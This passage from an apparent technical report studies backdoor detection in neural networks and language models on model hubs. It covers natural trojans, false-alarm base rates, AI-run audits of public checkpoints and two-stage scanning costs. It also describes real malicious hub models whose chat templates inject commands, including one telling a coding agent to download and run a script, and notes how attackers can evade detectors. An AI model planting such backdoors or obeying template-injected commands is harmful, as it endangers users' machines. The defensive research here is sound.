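In a natural trojan, a feature works like a trigger even though nobody tampered with the training. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies facilities from aerial photographs. In its training pictures, schools often have a soccer field nearby and military bases rarely do, so the network learns to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it. The TrojAI researchers looked for natural trojans in several ways.

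They started by taking each team's best detector in each of the first twelve rounds and listing the clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. The lists total 126 models out of 1,730, or 7%, and the share ranged from 1% to 14% by round. In some rounds, the listed models tended to have had stronger adversarial training or to share a dataset. In one text round, half of the 36 listed models were trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. But many models with the same settings were not on these lists, and a detector can be wrong about a clean model that has no natural trojan.

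In a more direct test, the researchers took clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from the last image-classification round and used gradients to design patches that would make each one misread signs in a consistent way. The smallest patches covered 5 to 15% of the sign, about the same as the planted triggers. Some patches for backdoored models reproduced the attacker's trigger. When the researchers excluded these, the rest worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. Plain black patches and random noise did worse, so the patches worked because of their optimised content.

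A trigger search therefore can't show by itself that someone planted the trigger it finds. The best clue in this test was reliability, since the planted triggers almost always worked and the optimised patches generally worked less often. An attacker can remove that clue by accepting a less reliable backdoor. For example, the paraphrased payload that evaded BAIT appeared in responses to only 49% of triggered prompts, so a defender who dismissed unreliable triggers as natural would have missed it.

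The TrojAI researchers also measured shortcuts like the soccer field. They fine-tuned a classifier on satellite pictures of about 60 kinds of facility, then compared its error rates under different conditions, such as the time of day or the amount of cloud. If the model gets $m$ of $n$ pictures wrong under a condition and $m'$ of $n'$ wrong otherwise, the score is

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

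where $p = m/n$, $p' = m'/n'$ and $p^*$ is the error rate over all the pictures. With invented numbers, 30 errors in 100 morning pictures and 100 errors in 1,000 others give a score of 5.9. Anything beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance in a single comparison.

For military facilities, pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock scored −14.3 against the rest. The researchers tried many time windows and kept the most extreme, which inflates the score, but hardly to that level. The calculation also assumes that the hour is unrelated to the rest of the picture. If some bases were photographed mostly at that hour, the bases themselves could be the cause. The researchers suggest checking whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms, but did not do so.

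Much less is known about language models. Reese and colleagues define a natural trojan in a language model as harmful behaviour picked up from biases or accidental patterns in ordinary training text. They found very little earlier work on natural trojans and did not count any cases themselves. Their experiments used only planted backdoors. One copy of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights had the trigger "thick", and another had "seriously". Each trigger word received more attention in its own copy than in the other copy or the clean model. This might help to tell planted triggers from natural ones, but a natural trojan is also a pattern the model has learned to react to, so it could attract extra attention as well.

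Some indirect evidence suggests that such inputs are common. The gradient search by Hughes and colleagues repeatedly found refusal-suppressing strings that nobody had planted, and the search by Li and colleagues flagged 13 of 80 clean models for long summaries.

### Hidden rules that the owner wanted

A model can also have a real trigger and payload that its owner asked for, such as a fingerprint or a permitted redirect. Even a perfect detector would flag these models.

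Bulut's brief to GPT-6 Astra removed nearly all such alarms on the small Gemma model. On the billion-weight version, GPT-6 Astra still flagged two of nine models with a permitted redirect, because its analysis indicated a second change that the brief did not cover.

Bulut also points out that the clean models in other detectors' tests do ordinary tasks, and apparently none of them has a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. Published false positive rates may therefore understate the rate on a hub, where some models do have such rules. A hub's only brief is the uploader's description of the model, which isn't trustworthy because an attacker could describe the payload there as a feature.

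### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a hub has a million models, 100 of them backdoored, and a scanner detects 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 2.2% of the clean ones. It would flag 88 backdoored models and about 22,000 clean ones, so only 0.4% of its alarms would be real. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the detection rate on backdoors with a fixed reply, and Bulut measured the false positive rate on clean fine-tunes. They used different methods, and no scanner has achieved both rates in one test.

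In general, if a share $\pi$ of models is backdoored, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same alarm is much more likely to be real for a company that already has reason to distrust its supplier. If the company puts the chance of a backdoor at 10% beforehand, an alarm raises it to 82%. For half the alarms on the hub to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one clean model in 11,000.

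No existing test could show that a detector is that good. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ clean models is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which puts an upper limit of 21% on its false alarm rate. At that rate, it would flag about 210,000 of the clean models on the hub. To show a rate below one in 11,000, researchers would need to test about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm, far more than the 320 in Bulut's main test.

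### Two language models audit 103 public checkpoints

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), who developed the neuron-editing attack, ran one of the few tests on models that people download. In *Lazare, veni foras*, they collected 103 public checkpoints (saved sets of weights) and made 114 backdoored ones by editing a few neurons in three of the same models. They then had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audit every checkpoint separately.

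An auditor had up to two hours per checkpoint. It could read the weights and run the model, but it had no reference model and no hint about the trigger, the payload or where to look. The auditor could call the checkpoint tampered with or clean, or say that it couldn't tell.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Flagged | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 backdoored | 83 | 0 | 31 |
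| GPT-6 Astra | 103 public | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 backdoored | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 public | 2 | 96 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra never judged a checkpoint clean. For a hub that blocks only flagged models, it would be a better auditor than Claude Opus 5.5, because it made more detections and raised fewer false alarms. But a hub that requires a clean verdict would block every checkpoint if it used GPT-6 Astra, and would let through 47 of the 114 backdoored checkpoints if it used Claude Opus 5.5.

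The false positive rates are about 1% and 2%, but they were measured on only 103 public checkpoints, so the true rates could be as high as 4.5% and 6%. Zeng and colleagues also had to assume that these checkpoints were clean. The detection rates apply to only one kind of attack on three base models.

They also built an automatic detector for the same attack. It looks in the last layer for neurons that have unusually large or small weights or that push strongly towards a single token. It caught 32 of 35 backdoored checkpoints but flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, too many for a hub to rely on the detector alone.

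### Scanning in two stages

A hub can reduce both the computation and the number of false alarms by running a fast scan on every model and a slower one only on those it flags. If the two scans take $c_1$ and $c_2$ GPU-hours per model, and the first flags a share $q$ of the models, the average is

$$c_1 + q\,c_2$$

Hugging Face, the best-known public hub, had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). For the budget below, we assume that each one is a language model with 8 billion weights, although many are smaller or are not language models, and that one in 10,000 (327 in total) is backdoored.

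The first scan has the 88% and 2.2% rates from above and takes two minutes, which is optimistic. The second is an audit with GPT-6 Astra's rates, counting "no verdict" as a pass. Each audit uses a GPU for the full two hours, and the table leaves out the computation for running GPT-6 Astra itself.

| Plan | GPU-hours | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast scan only | 109,000 | 288 | 72,000 |
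| Audit of every model | 6.5 million | 238 | 31,800 |
| Fast scan, then audit of flagged models | 254,000 | 210 | 700 |

With the two-stage plan, 23% of the final alarms are real. A thousand GPUs would finish in about 11 days, and people could then look at the remaining 910 models one by one.

The figure of 700 assumes that the two scans make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to flag the same clean models, as the TrojAI results suggest can happen, the second scan removes fewer false alarms. In the worst case, the fast scan would flag all 31,800 clean models that the audit would wrongly flag, and all of them would remain flagged after the second stage. It therefore helps if the two scans use different kinds of evidence, such as the weights for one and the model's behaviour for the other.

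Missed backdoors add up too. The plan misses 117 of the 327, and an attacker who can evade either scan gets through.

When only flagged models get a slower second scan, the total compute depends mostly on the first scan's false positive rate. The guided search by Li and colleagues takes roughly 60 hours for a model of this size, including calibration. Running it on every model would take 196 million GPU-hours, and running it only on flagged models would take 4.3 million. In the second case, making the fast first scan twice as fast would reduce the total by about 1%, while halving its false positive rate would reduce the total by almost half.

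Loading time also limits how useful a faster first scan can be. At two bytes per weight, these models total 52 petabytes. A machine that reads a gigabyte per second needs 16 seconds to load each one, so it hardly matters whether the check takes a tenth of a second or a full second. Adapters are much smaller, so they are easier to scan in bulk. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue for reading adapters' weights because running thousands of them on test inputs is impractical.

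*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage scanner for adapters that the security company CrowdStrike built to catch backdoored models before deployment. As Bulut describes it, the first stage finds tokens that correspond to the directions in which an adapter pushes the model's output. If those tokens look suspicious, the second stage uses the model's next-token probabilities to search for a trigger. This combination suits the budget, but the evidence for this scanner is the company's own account, not a blind test.

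### What attackers have put on public hubs

Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million repositories for malicious files, but not for backdoors in the weights, and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads.

Two of them have a remote-control program for Windows hidden at the end of the model file, after the weights, in a part that the software loading the model does not read. On 26 November, after the program was in place, the attacker changed the chat template, a short script that formats the conversation before the model reads it, so that the model starts every answer with a command. A user who runs the command unpacks and starts the hidden program. Anyone who had checked only the template before that date would have found nothing wrong, so a hub has to scan a model again whenever its files change.

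The other three models come closer to having a backdoor, because the attack has a trigger and a payload. When the user types "What is", their template adds an instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains. The rule is readable text in the template, so a defender can find it there without a trigger search or any analysis of the weights.

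There appears to be no documented case of an attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a public model. Zeng and colleagues describe the nearest example, a 2023 demonstration in which researchers at Mithril Security edited the language model GPT-J-6B to state a particular falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model did as well as the original on standard benchmarks. Researchers have also published backdoored models for others to study, and Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two for their tests.

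The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Nobody seems to have scanned the weights of a whole hub for backdoors, and a backdoor that works as intended gives ordinary users nothing to report. The assumption of one backdoored model in 10,000 could therefore be far too low or far too high. Even if the hub had no backdoored models, the two-stage scan would flag about 700 models.
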